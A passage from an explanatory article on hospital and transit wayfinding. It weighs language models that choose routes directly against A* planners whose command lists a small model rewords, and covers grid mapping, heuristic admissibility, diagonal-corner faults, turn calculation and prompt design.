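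Vafa and colleagues traced the problem to the way the models treated intersections. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets, with the same destination, have the same choices from then on. On a test of whether the models treated such taxis alike, where the true map scores 1, the shortest-paths model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The continuations the models allowed often depended on how the taxi had arrived.

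The researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

A route planner doesn't have this weakness because it searches the graph from the current intersection. A driver who misses a turn gets a new route as good as if the trip had begun there.

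Better training has helped only a little. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models on the same kind of shortest-path data to predict several turns ahead and to keep their internal states consistent with the real route. Their best model produced valid routes 99.8% of the time without forced turns. When each step had a 1% chance of a forced turn, that rate fell to 73.3%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training.

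### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). Vafa and colleagues had judged the model's map from its routes, while Beckmann and colleagues examined the numbers inside the network as it ran and found a highly accurate map.

The network had a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection. By matching these patterns, the researchers could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also correctly predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to for 89% of the moves they tested.

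A pattern inside a network may have no influence on its output, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing it. They replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from that intersection, which it never did without the edit.

A model with a good map can still choose a street that doesn't exist, because thousands of patterns representing intersections overlap in a small part of its network. The pattern for the true position is usually by far the strongest. When it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model picks a turn that is legal there but may not exist at the true position. This often does no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns. A model that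 misplaces a taxi by one corner may still choose a legal turn, and it can recover the taxi's position from the patterns for earlier intersections.

The trouble mostly came late in long rides. The signal for the taxi's true position was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in training, but 5.4% of those in a test with distant destinations. In that test, the model reached the destination on 81% of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

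These interventions are strong evidence that the random-walk model often failed because it lost track of its position. Hou and colleagues found the same kind of failure in robots that had a correct route but misjudged how much of it they had completed. The distorted map drawn from the model's routes therefore doesn't show that the network had learned a distorted map, and people shouldn't cite it as proof that language models cannot learn a street layout.

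The cause of a wrong turn matters to developers because it allows for remedies other than a planner. Software could track the position outside the model and supply it at every step, or developers could add more long rides to the training data. A planner is a simple way to do this tracking, because it stores the current position as a value that cannot degrade.

The new explanation does not extend to the shortest-paths model, whose success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.69 with a few detours. When Beckmann and colleagues applied their method to that model, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections, so the original diagnosis of a poor internal map still looks right for it. A model seems to learn less about the streets from efficient routes than from aimless ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a navigation model on sensible trips.

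All these models were fairly small, used an old design, and were trained only on compass directions, so the results do not predict how a current chat model would perform when given a street map. But they show that testing next turns, or even whole undisturbed routes, can miss a serious weakness.

### The errors that remain after separation

With a planner in charge of the route, a visitor can still go astray for other reasons. The chance that everything goes right is a product:

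P(all right) = P(request understood) × P(map right) × P(planner right) × P(wording faithful) × P(visitor follows)

Each factor is the probability that a stage succeeds if the earlier ones have. For example, the last factor is the share of visitors given correct directions who follow them. The formula therefore doesn't assume that the stages are independent. It slightly understates arrivals, because some visitors will find the X-ray department despite a mistake.

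Haque and colleagues say that A* search guarantees "accurate optimal routes in each iteration", but that covers only the planner's factor.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the stages interact. In a group of 1,000 hospital visitors, the system identifies the intended destination for 98%, the map is right for 97% of their trips, the planner works for 99.9%, and 95% of visitors follow correct directions without a mistake. Each route has ten lines, and the language model changes the meaning of 0.5% of lines when it rewords them. The chance that all ten lines keep their meaning is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, so rewording introduces errors into about 5% of routes.

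A program that compares the sentences with the command list can catch many of these errors. Suppose it catches 95% of them, and the system replaces each faulty line with a correct template sentence. The error rate per line falls from 0.5% to 0.025%, and the share of spoiled routes falls from about 5% to about 0.25%. The number of visitors still on course after each stage is:

| Stage | Without a check | With a check |
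|---|---|---|
| Request understood | 980 | 980 |
| Map right | 951 | 951 |
| Planner right | 950 | 950 |
| Wording faithful | 903 | 947 |
| Visitor follows | 858 | 900 |

Without a check, rewording the directions causes 46 visitors to get lost, more than any other stage. With a check, that number falls to about two, and most of the visitors who still get lost do so because they misread good directions or because the map is wrong. The hospital would then gain more from better signs and a new survey of the building than from a better language model.

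An average error rate can also hide which trips are affected. A map that is right for 97% of trips may be wrong on every trip to one department, while rewording errors can occur on trips to any destination. The hospital should therefore measure the error rate for each destination as well as the overall rate.

The same numbers allow a comparison with a model that chooses the route itself. The figures for requests, maps and visitors stay the same, and the model's accuracy over ten steps replaces the figures for the planner and the wording. If the model is right on 86% of steps, 200 of the 1,000 visitors complete their routes without an error. That number rises to 817 at 99% accuracy per step and 894 at 99.9%.

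Separation without a check, at 858, is therefore better than a model that errs on one step in a hundred but worse than one that errs on one in a thousand. Separation reduces route errors if the model makes fewer errors per line when it rewords than it would make per step when it plans. It usually should, because copying "south" is easier than working out that south is the right way. A model that plans with 99.9% accuracy would probably make rewording errors on far fewer than one line in 200. But this isn't guaranteed, and in some systems rewording may add as many errors as the planner removes, or more.

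A command list also makes checking easier. If the model chose the route, a developer has to compute the right path, or at least look up every link on the map, to check it, and that requires most of a planner anyway.

### If models keep improving

The most natural objection to separation is that models will soon make too few errors for a planner to be useful. The compounding formula gives this some support. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions to a running total a model could complete in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, and at that rate a ten-step route would be entirely correct 99.9% of the time. All three models date from 2025 and have stronger successors.

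*LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, cautions that larger models get better at single steps but their errors still compound. That is true for tasks with thousands of steps, but a walk through a hospital might have ten. For a route that short, compounding is a weak argument against a model that errs once in 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers from a list is much easier than finding a way around furniture. The models in the indoor tests were far less accurate than this, but they were also older models. For short routes and a clear, machine-readable map, a current model may already choose routes almost perfectly.

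A better model does not improve the other stages. It cannot account for a corridor that closed this morning unless somebody enters the closure, and it does not stop visitors from turning too early. Better models also reword more accurately, so a separated system improves too when its developer installs a newer model.

### If the model writes its own search program

A model that can run code can write a shortest-path program, run it on the map and report the result, instead of picking each turn itself. This removes most of the compounding of errors, because the program does the search and the model makes only a few decisions.

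Having the model write the route-planning program is also a form of separation, since a conventional algorithm still finds the route. A developer can have the model write the planner once, test it on hundreds of trips and then keep it. If the model instead writes a new program for every visitor, each visitor relies on one that the developer hasn't tested and that may mishandle stairs or one-way doors.

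As with any tool call, the model can still send the program the wrong input. In the MD5 experiment, Pai and Xian first let the model call tools that were always exact. When a run produced a wrong code, the error began where the model passed a wrong number to a tool or left out part of the procedure. The later calculations were correct, but they used bad input. Similarly, a search program given the wrong starting cell will return a good route from the wrong place.

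The researchers then replaced the exact tools with a second language model, which computed every operation three times and returned the majority answer. The two models could still produce correct codes without conventional arithmetic, which shows that models can carry out long exact procedures. For giving directions, however, this design would replace a calculation that needs little compute with hundreds of model calls that can each go wrong.

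### Public transport routes without a map

In *TransitLM*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical alternative, training a model to produce routes directly, without a map or a planner at the time of the request. The researchers work for Amap, a navigation platform owned by Alibaba. They took nearly 13 million planning sessions in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu from one day of Amap's logs, covering 120,845 stations and 13,666 bus and underground lines. They trained small models on these sessions, the largest with four billion parameters.

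Each station has its own symbol in the model's vocabulary, so the model cannot make up a station by combining fragments of names. It can still put real stations in an order that no line serves.

The researchers tested the models on 10,000 later requests and checked whether each pair of consecutive stations was actually connected. Two versions of the largest model produced fully connected routes 97.0% and 97.9% of the time. Of those connected routes, 71.0% and 73.7% used exactly the same lines and stations as the reference route. The reference was the platform's top suggestion, which the traveller had also chosen. A route that differs from it may still be good, since cities often have several good connections between two places.

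Transit routes in the training data average almost 14 stops. At that length, if errors are independent, a model that produces 97.9% of routes without a gap gets roughly 99.8% of individual links right. Even that small error rate per link leaves about one route in fifty with a gap.

General-purpose models did much worse from memory. In a simpler test, where models only had to state where to board and get off, the best of six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced connected routes 75.5% of the time, and the worst did so 45% of the time. When the researchers gave the same models candidate routes from Amap's planner, all six scored between 96.5% and 98.3%. Access to a planner almost erased the difference between the models, so a developer who has one gains little from choosing a model that produces better routes from memory.

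In the test with complete lists of stations, three general models were given the planner's suggestions, but between 1.9% and 3.3% of their answers still contained a break. Some of these breaks may reflect differences between the live service and the researchers' fixed copy of the network. But if most are copying errors, they are the same kind of damage that a rewording model can do to a command list, and about as common as the invented example above assumed. Comparing each answer with the planner's own list would catch these errors.

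TransitLM's best model did about as well on this test as the general models with a planner. It has only four billion parameters and no map, so the result shows that a language model can learn a transport network. Planners are still needed, though, because the model learned to imitate Amap's planner, which generated the routes in its training data. A city without a planner would have no such logs to train a model on.

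The model also does worse where it has seen fewer examples. For trips from the areas with the fewest requests, the share of connected routes fell to 89.8%, and the share of exact matches among them fell to 38.2%. A planner uses the same search for a quiet suburb as for the city centre, provided its map covers both.

Guo and colleagues describe the model as a complement to routing engines and warn that it cannot guarantee a valid route. They recommend that anyone who deploys it check its routes and have a fallback. But a program that checks whether two stations are connected needs a current map of the network, and the model was supposed to work without one.

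### Repeatability, cost, audits and closures

Repeatability, which supporters of planners often cite, is probably their weakest reply to these objections. Software can also make a language model give the same answer each time, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, and Guo and colleagues used settings meant to make their results reproducible. But results can depend on which service runs the model. In Pai and Xian's experiment, the model that got 21 of 34 codes right on one hosting service completed only two runs on another, and both codes were wrong. A hospital that rents a model could get different directions without changing anything itself.

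The planner's advantage is clearer in the work needed to build and update it, at least once a map exists. Training the largest TransitLM model took about six days on 64 specialised chips. Adding a station to the model requires a new symbol and more training, while adding one to a planner's map requires a node and a few links. Making an accurate map of a building also takes a lot of work, but a model that chooses the route needs the same information in some form, whether as a floor plan or as millions of past trips.

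When a visitor complains about a wrong turn, an engineer can check the command list to see whether the planner produced the error. If it did, the engineer can look for the faulty link in the map, correct it and run the trip again. Beckmann and colleagues could explain most of the illegal moves in their taxi model, but only by comparing patterns across its 48 layers and editing them one at a time. Few hospitals could investigate a complaint that way, and they would not learn from the explanation how to prevent the next error.

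Closures are the best reason to keep a planner. If a flood shuts a corridor, staff can remove its link from the graph, and no later route will use it. TransitLM has no such link to remove. The researchers tested it about three months later without retraining and found almost no loss of quality, so it still works well after the gradual changes of an ordinary season. But it represents the network as it was when the logs were made, so it would keep recommending a line that had stopped running that morning.

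A developer could mention the closure in the request, and a capable general model would usually take it into account. That may be reliable enough for a tourist avoiding a closed café, but not for a wheelchair user if the closed link is the only lift.

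## Drawing the map and computing the route

A planner can't route anyone around a closed corridor until someone has put the corridor on its map. In Grid2Guide, people do much of the mapping by hand, and the A* algorithm then finds a route in a few milliseconds. A* provably returns the path with the lowest total weight under certain conditions, so when a planner that uses it gives a bad route, the usual cause is the map, the weights or the rules about which moves are possible.

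### From a floor plan to a grid

Haque and colleagues started with public floor plans of three airports and a shopping mall. They cropped out the legends and notes, marked the walkable and blocked areas on a grid laid over each image, and saved the result as a mask, an image that shows only those two kinds of area. A program then divided the mask into cells and stored a 1 for each walkable cell and a 0 for each blocked one. This happens once per map, because every later search can reuse the grid.

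The grids ranged from 30 by 107 cells for Bergamo Airport to 120 by 190 for Bologna, with each cell covering roughly ten by ten pixels. Some cells contain both floor and wall. Haque and colleagues count a cell as blocked if obstacles cover more than half of it. (One version of the paper swaps the two outcomes in the text, but a figure shows the intended rule.)

This majority rule tolerates rough edges in a hand-drawn mask, but it can erase a thin wall. A wall two pixels thick covers only about 20 of the 100 pixels in each cell it crosses, so those cells are marked as free unless the person drawing the mask makes the wall thicker.

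*Theta* (Daniel, Nash and colleagues, 2014), which covers work on robots and video games, describes a stricter rule that blocks any cell containing part of an obstacle. This rule keeps thin walls but can close doorways. If cells are a metre wide, a 90-centimetre doorway is narrower than a cell, so every cell in the doorway also contains some wall and counts as blocked.

The majority rule can remove doorways too if the cells are coarse. In a two-metre cell, a 90-centimetre opening through a thick wall leaves 55% of the cell blocked, so the whole cell is marked as blocked and the room behind it has no entrance on the map. Smaller cells help with both problems, although halving their width quadruples their number. A developer can also correct the doors by hand after the conversion.

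Runestone Academy's *Section 3.5 Glossary* defines an occupancy grid with a third state, "unknown", which Grid2Guide lacks. This state would be useful for an unsurveyed hospital wing. The planner could avoid the unknown cells, and staff could see that the cells need surveying rather than assume they are walls.

### Lifts, stairs and destinations

Grid2Guide uses a separate grid for each floor. Someone adds links by hand between the cells where a staircase, lift or escalator meets each floor. Every link works in both directions, and the paper describes no difference between the three types. A planner using this map could send a visitor up an escalator that only runs down, or a wheelchair user to the stairs. To prevent this, a developer can record the type of each link and make escalators one-way.

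The links also need realistic weights. If a lift ride has the same weight as walking one cell, the planner may route someone up a floor, along an upstairs corridor and down again to save a few steps. A ride that takes as long as walking 30 cells should have a weight of about 30.

Each destination also needs a cell. On the Birmingham airport map, which has 90 rows and 130 columns, the Southwest gate is at x = 53, y = 16, which means column 53, row 16. The published search algorithm takes the row first, so a programmer who passes 53, 16 would set the destination to row 53, column 16, which is also on the map. If that cell is free and connected to the start, the planner will return the shortest route there instead of to the gate.

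### How A* searches the grid

A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. It ranks each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the cost of a whole route through n.

The search works as follows:

1. Put the start on the list with g = 0.
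2. Take the cell with the lowest f off the list. If it is the goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
3. Otherwise, look at each neighbour that the traveller can move to. If the path through the current cell is the cheapest found so far to that neighbour, store its new g and the cell it came from, and put it on the list.
4. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, there is no route.

The hospital from the earlier examples fits on a grid of 25 cells:

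| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entrance | free | free | free | free |
| 2 | free | pharmacy | pharmacy | pharmacy | free |
| 3 | free, by the café | pharmacy | pharmacy | pharmacy | free |
| 4 | free | pharmacy | pharmacy | pharmacy | X-ray |
| 5 | free | free | free | free | free |

A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2, about 1.41, the distance between the centres of diagonal neighbours. In this example, a diagonal move is allowed only if both cells beside it are free. Every diagonal here passes a corner of the pharmacy, so the visitor can make only straight moves.

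The estimate in Grid2Guide is max(dx, dy), where dx and dy are the numbers of columns and rows between a cell and the goal. The entrance is four columns and three rows from X-ray, so its estimate is 4. A* then takes cells off the list in this order:

| Order | Cell | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (entrance) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | C1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | A2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
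| 5 | D1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | A3 (café) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | E1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | E2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | E3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | E4 (X-ray) | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The search starts along the main corridor, then tries the passage past the café at steps 4 and 6, when its cells have the lowest f or tie for it. It never explores A4, which ties with other cells at an f of 7 but has the lowest g among them. Tracing back from X-ray gives a path that goes 4 cells east, then 3 cells south, at a cost of 7, compared with 9 for the route past the café.

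When cells tie on f, the example takes the one with the higher g. Daniel and colleagues use this rule for A* on grids because it usually reduces the number of cells explored. The choice does not affect the cost of the final path, but if two routes tie, the program needs a fixed rule to return the same one every time.

### When A* returns a cheapest path

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). They proved that it finds a cheapest path, if any path exists, under two conditions:

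- Every move costs at least some fixed amount greater than zero.
- The estimate h never exceeds the true remaining cost.

Their example of a safe estimate is the straight-line distance between two cities, because no road between them can be shorter.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shortest route has length 7, and A* is about to stop with a route of length 9. Some cell on the shortest route must still be on the list, with its correct g. Its h is not too high, so its f is at most 7. The goal, reached by the longer route, has an f of 9. A* always takes the lowest f first, so it would have explored that cell before stopping.

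The program must therefore keep searching until it removes the goal from the list. If it stopped when the goal first appeared there, it could return a route before finding a better one.

In the original algorithm, A* can return to a cell it has already explored if it later finds a cheaper path there. The version in Grid2Guide never explores a cell twice. This is safe if the estimate is also consistent, which means that for any move from u to v with cost c(u, v),

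h(u) ≤ c(u, v) + h(v)

On a single floor, max(dx, dy) meets this condition because one move changes it by at most 1 and every move has a weight of at least 1.

Links between floors can break both this condition and the rule against overestimates. Suppose someone cropped two floor plans differently, so that a lift is in column 10 on one floor and column 40 on the next. If the lift ride has a weight of 5, an estimate based on columns may assign 30 to the same move, and A* could then miss the lowest-weight route. The developer can line up the two grids or use an estimate of zero whenever the goal is on another floor. Zero is always safe, but it makes the search explore more cells.

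### A tighter estimate

The estimate max(dx, dy) treats a diagonal move as if it cost 1. For grids where it costs √2, Uras, Koenig and Hernández, in *Subgoal Graphs for Optimal Pathfinding in Eight-Neighbor Grids* (2013), use a tighter estimate, the octile distance. It equals

h = max(dx, dy) + (√2 − 1) · min(dx, dy)

This estimate is the exact length of the shortest path without obstacles. Obstacles can only make the path longer, so the estimate never exceeds the true length. max(dx, dy) is never larger than this estimate, so it never exceeds the true length either.

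At the hospital entrance, the tighter estimate is 4 + 0.414 × 3 = 5.24 instead of 4. With either estimate, the search explores the same nine cells before it reaches X-ray. The true value is 7, and neither estimate takes the pharmacy into account.

The difference can be large in an open hall. If the goal is 100 columns and 100 rows away, the shortest path has a length of about 141. The simpler estimate is only 100, so A* has to explore about 4,000 cells to rule out shorter paths. The tighter estimate equals the path's true length, so A* can follow the diagonal and explore only 100 cells. A developer who already has the simpler version would still gain little by changing it in a system where the language model takes many seconds.

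Either estimate has to use the same units as the costs. Some programs avoid decimals by setting the cost of a straight move to 10 and a diagonal one to 14, as in *Finetuning Randomized Heuristic Search For 2D Path Planning* (2015). If a developer multiplied the octile formula by 10 without rounding √2 down to 1.4, the estimate for a single diagonal move would be 14.14. That exceeds the true cost of 14, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

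### Diagonal moves through a closed corner

A planner can meet all these conditions and still produce wrong routes. The published algorithm in Grid2Guide, for example, checks before each move that the next cell is on the map and free, but it does not check the two cells on either side of a diagonal move.

In the hospital, this lets a visitor go diagonally from D1 to E2 past the corner of the pharmacy, which shortens the path from 7 to 3 + 1.41 + 2 = 6.41. A person would walk around the corner, and Haque and colleagues wanted diagonal moves for "shortcuts around sharp corners". But the diagonal move is awkward to describe, because "southeast 1 cell" replaces a clear turn from one corridor into the other.

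The fault becomes serious if a flood closes E1, where the two corridors meet. Staff mark the cell as blocked, and the only way to X-ray is now past the café. But D1 and E2 are still free, so the algorithm moves diagonally between the flooded cell and the pharmacy. It returns the same path, with the same cost of 6.41, to every visitor, so running the search again won't reveal the error.

Sloping walls can cause the same problem without a closure. On a grid, a thin diagonal wall may become a row of blocked cells that touch only at their corners, and the planner can pass between any two of them.

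Researchers disagree about diagonal moves partly because they assume travellers of different widths. Daniel and colleagues let a straight line pass between blocked cells that touch diagonally, "for simplicity", which makes sense for a point with no width. *UPath* (2026), a paper on grid pathfinding, requires only the destination cell to be free. Uras and colleagues assume the traveller is as wide as a cell, so both cells beside the diagonal must be free. *Reducing Redundant Work in Jump Point Search* (2023) has the same restriction, as does the route planner in *AirPlayground* (2026), a test of navigation for flying robots.

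For people in a building, the stricter rule is the better choice. If G is the grid, with 1 for a free cell, a diagonal move from (i, j) to (i + a, j + b) should require

G(i + a, j + b) = G(i + a, j) = G(i, j + b) = 1

where a and b are each 1 or −1. Adding this test takes a line or two of code. Haque and colleagues may have had such a test in their program and left it out of the published algorithm, but a developer who copies the algorithm will copy the fault.

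### A straight move that costs ten

The paper also gives inconsistent costs for a straight move: 1 in the algorithm and 10 in the description of the experiments. A diagonal move costs √2 in both. Haque and colleagues' revision of 29 August 2025 still contains both figures for the straight move.

If a straight move costs 10 and a diagonal move costs about 1.414, two moves east cost 20, but a move northeast followed by one southeast reaches the same cell for 2.83. The planner would therefore make visitors zigzag in any corridor at least two cells wide. Over 100 cells, the zigzag costs 141, compared with 1,000 for the straight line.

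A* would still be working correctly. Both estimates remain below the true cost, so the zigzag is the lowest-cost path under those costs, and the mistake is in the costs.

The 10 may be a misprint for 1.0, or a leftover from the convention of using 10 for straight moves and 14 for diagonal ones. The paper's sample command list includes "Go N 3 steps", which would be unlikely in open space if the value were 10. Anyone who has the program could settle this by drawing a few routes on the floor plan.

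### Other map and cost faults

A correct search can also fail because the building has changed or the planner has the wrong information about the trip. Each fault tends to show up in a particular way:

| Fault | Likely sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated map | Visitors keep reporting the same dead end, or arrive at a department's old location | Survey that area again and correct the map |
| New closure | A route that worked yesterday suddenly fails | Block the cells and recompute the route |
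| Doorway lost in a coarse cell | The planner finds no way into a room that people use, or takes a long detour | Use smaller cells or open the doorway by hand |
| Thin wall lost in a cell | A route is surprisingly short and crosses a wall on the floor plan | Thicken the wall in the mask |
| Wrong start position | The first instruction makes no sense where the visitor is standing | Ask the visitor to confirm a nearby landmark |
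| Missing step-free requirement | A wheelchair user reaches a staircase | Remove the stairs from that user's graph |

Haque and colleagues suggest that future systems use sensors to update the grid when crowds, maintenance or barriers block a corridor. A hospital could start with something simpler, such as a page where staff mark a corridor as closed.

When the search finds no route, the Grid2Guide algorithm returns an empty list. The system should then show a fixed message, such as "There is no open route to X-ray. Please ask at reception." If the empty list is instead passed to a language model with a request for directions, the model may make some up.

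Haque and colleagues supplied the start and goal cells for the 80 test routes themselves, so the experiment could not reveal errors in finding the visitor's position. The published algorithm also doesn't check whether the start cell is free. If an inaccurate position puts the visitor inside a wall, the path may come out on the wrong side of the wall.

*AirPlayground* moves the start and goal to nearby free cells within a limited distance and rejects the task if it finds none. Indoors, the nearest free cell could still be in the next room, so a visitor should confirm any corrected position before setting off.

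Giving stairs a higher weight helps people who prefer to avoid them, but it doesn't guarantee a step-free route for people who cannot use them. If a staircase has a weight of 100 and the detour to a lift has a weight of 120, the planner will still choose the stairs.

### Choosing the map and the planner

A grid suits open spaces such as airport halls, where people can walk in many directions. Each move on the grid has to follow one of eight directions, so a path across an open hall can be up to about 8% longer than a straight line. The difference matters little to pedestrians, because they will walk straight across anyway.

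For a building that is mostly corridors, a corridor graph is usually easier to check. It works like a road graph, with nodes at junctions, doors, lifts and destinations. The hospital example would need only a few nodes. Staff could read through the links and mark each one as open, closed or step-free. The graph has no diagonal moves between cells, so it also avoids the corner fault. Someone has to draw it, but Grid2Guide already relies on people to mark the walkable areas and add the links between floors.

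Other kinds of graph have drawbacks for walking directions. Daniel and colleagues point out that a Voronoi graph, which keeps paths away from obstacles, can produce routes much longer than necessary. A visibility graph, which joins obstacle corners that have a clear line between them, gives the shortest paths, but the number of links can grow with the square of the number of cells.

Outdoors, a routing service is normally better than a custom planner because its operator maintains the road map and may know about traffic and closures. A hospital needs its own planner if no service has an up-to-date map of its corridors. For a trip that starts at home, a developer can combine the two, but must make sure the service takes visitors to the entrance where the indoor route begins.

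Speed should rarely decide between these options. Haque and colleagues report average search times on an ordinary desktop processor from 0.77 milliseconds for the Birmingham airport map to 4.23 milliseconds for the shopping mall. Uras and colleagues found paths on video game maps about 25 times faster than A* after less than 50 milliseconds of preparation, and about 165 times faster with more preparation. Those maps have up to about a million cells (1,024 by 1,024), while the largest floor plan in Grid2Guide has 22,800.

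## Turning the path into commands and having the model reword them

A* returns a path as a list of cells, which a visitor could not follow. A program shortens the list to a few commands, and templates or a language model turn those into sentences. The shortening is simple arithmetic, but an error in it can still produce wrong directions from a correct path.

### From cells to a command list

The path to X-ray in the 25-cell hospital is A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, E2, E3, E4. To turn it into commands, a program does the following:

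1. It compares each cell with the next to find the direction of the move: E, E, E, E, S, S, S.
2. It counts repeated moves: east 4 cells, south 3 cells.
3. It multiplies each count by the width of a cell. With five-metre cells, the visitor walks 20 metres east and 15 metres south.

Diagonal moves need an extra factor of √2, so "southeast 4 cells" is 28 metres, not 20.

Haque and colleagues follow the same procedure in Grid2Guide but leave the counts in "steps", as in "Go N 3 steps". A step means one grid cell, but a visitor will probably read it as a pace. If the cells are two metres wide, a visitor who takes three paces covers about two metres instead of six. Haque and colleagues mention that the grid size could supply real distances, and a developer should convert the steps before any text reaches a visitor.

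Compass directions can mislead too. "North" on a grid is the top of the floor plan, which may not be true north because architects often rotate a plan to fit the page. A visitor who checks a phone's compass may then walk the wrong way.

Open halls can produce needlessly long lists of commands. Suppose the goal is six columns east and three rows south, across open floor. Every shortest path has three diagonal moves and three straight ones, in any order. One order gives two commands, "southeast 3, east 3", while another gives six commands of one cell each. A* ranks these paths equally because they have the same length. Adding a small penalty for each turn makes the planner choose the simpler one, but the search must then track the direction of travel as well as the cell.

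### How merging steps can undo a correct route

Haque and colleagues deal with zigzags after the search. When the list has a single step south followed by a single step east, their program replaces the pair with one step southeast. It then merges consecutive diagonal steps, so two such pairs in a row become "southeast 2".

The published search algorithm should never produce a pair of steps for the program to merge. A step south and a step east have a total length of 2, while the diagonal move to the same cell has a length of 1.41. The algorithm allows the diagonal whenever that cell is free, which it must be if the path enters it, so the shortest path always takes the diagonal. The merging may be left over from a search that allowed only straight moves, which the paper shows for comparison.

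Merging a step south and a step east into one diagonal command becomes a problem once a developer corrects the search to allow a diagonal move only when both cells beside it are free. The southern cell is free, since the path uses it. If the eastern cell were free as well, the search would have chosen the diagonal. The pair therefore appears only where the eastern cell is blocked, and every merge sends the visitor through a blocked corner.

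For example, the toilets might be one cell south and one cell east of a reception desk, with a wall filling the cell directly east of the desk. The corrected planner returns "south 1, east 1", which goes around the wall. The merging program changes this to "southeast 1", which leads into it. A sighted visitor will probably walk around the wall, but a blind visitor may not know what went wrong.

Some merges would still describe the building well. A corridor that runs diagonally across the floor plan has stepped edges on a grid, and a person would describe walking along it as going "southeast". But the command list doesn't show whether a blocked corner is part of a diagonal wall or a solid corner that a person has to walk around.

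The simplest remedy is to leave out the merging. Merging is useful only if the planner makes no diagonal moves, and in that case the program should check that both cells beside each new diagonal are free.

A program can also test the finished command list by starting at the first cell and carrying out each command on the grid, under the same rule about corners. This catches the error involving the wall beside the reception desk. Comparing the final sentences with the list would miss it, because the error is in the list itself.

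### Left and right

Most people indoors need "left" and "right" instead of compass directions. A program can work these out by numbering the eight directions clockwise, from north = 0 and northeast = 1 to northwest = 7. The turn is

T = (new direction − old direction) mod 8

where "mod 8" means adding 8 if the result is negative. The values have fixed meanings:

| T | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | go straight on |
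| 1, 2, 3 | turn slightly right, right, sharply right |
| 4 | turn back |
| 5, 6, 7 | turn sharply left, left, slightly left |

On the way to X-ray, the visitor changes from east (2) to south (4). T is 2, so the instruction is "turn right".

Eight phrases are enough to describe turns on a grid. *Less is More* (Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) used twelve phrases, each covering 30 degrees, for routes through photographed buildings, where a turn can have any angle.

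The formula depends on which way the visitor is facing. Someone who has just come through the hospital entrance faces into the building, so the map only has to store that direction. A visitor who asks for directions halfway along a corridor could be facing either way, so the system should begin with an instruction that refers to something visible, such as "Walk with the pharmacy on your right."

After a lift ride in the middle of a route, the direction the visitor is facing is uncertain. Suppose a visitor walks east into a lift, rides up one floor and has to go north. If the doors open on the side where the visitor came in, the visitor steps out facing west and has to turn right. A program that assumes the visitor still faces east will say "turn left", which is correct only if the lift has a second door on the opposite side and that one opens.

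Grid2Guide's links between floors are enough to find a route, but not to work out the first turn after a lift ride. The map must also record the direction in which people leave the lift on each floor. It needs the same information for staircases, since many turn back on themselves at a landing. Grid2Guide avoids the problem by keeping compass directions, but visitors then have to work out which way is north after leaving a windowless lift.

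### Rewording with a small model

Haque and colleagues used TinyLlama, an open model with about 1.1 billion parameters, to reword the commands. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples pairing terse commands with conversational sentences, using a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

They prompt the model to write one numbered line per command, without adding or reordering steps. The first line should begin with "Start by walking", the middle ones with "Then walk" and the last with "Finally walk".

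The prompt is unclear or incomplete in places. The instruction to "keep the step number as given" could refer to the number of the line or the number of steps to walk. There is no instruction to keep the directions, presumably because this seemed obvious, although writing "north" in place of "south" is one of the worst mistakes the model could make. If a route has only one command, that command is both the first and the last, so the prompt requires it to open in two different ways.

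In one version of the paper, the prompt's worked example turns "Go East 3 steps" and "Go North 1 step" into two sentences. The second ends with "you will reach your destination", which is in neither command. This addition is harmless and helpful, but it gives the model an example of adding content just before the instruction not to add steps. The example also has no diagonal move and no middle step, so the model has no pattern to copy for either.

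Haque and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly to correct common errors, and they say each model needs its own revisions. They also describe the method as independent of the model. A developer can swap in another model, but should expect to repeat the prompt revisions and testing.

After the model has written its text, a program checks the format by matching a simple pattern. A check for numbered lines would accept "2. Then walk north for 3 steps" even if the command was to walk south.

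Queries took between 14 and 17 seconds on average, depending on the map, and the model accounted for almost all of that time. Haque and colleagues present the system as suitable for phones, but they timed it on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor, and a phone could well be slower. The computer's graphics card, which they didn't use, might have made the model faster.

A hospital may be able to avoid making visitors wait by having the model reword every route in advance. Three entrances and 50 destinations make 150 routes, which the model could reword in 40 minutes at about 16 seconds each. Staff could read the results before the system showed the stored text to visitors. If a closure changed a route, the system could switch to templates until someone had approved new wording.

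### Templates, rewording and locked values

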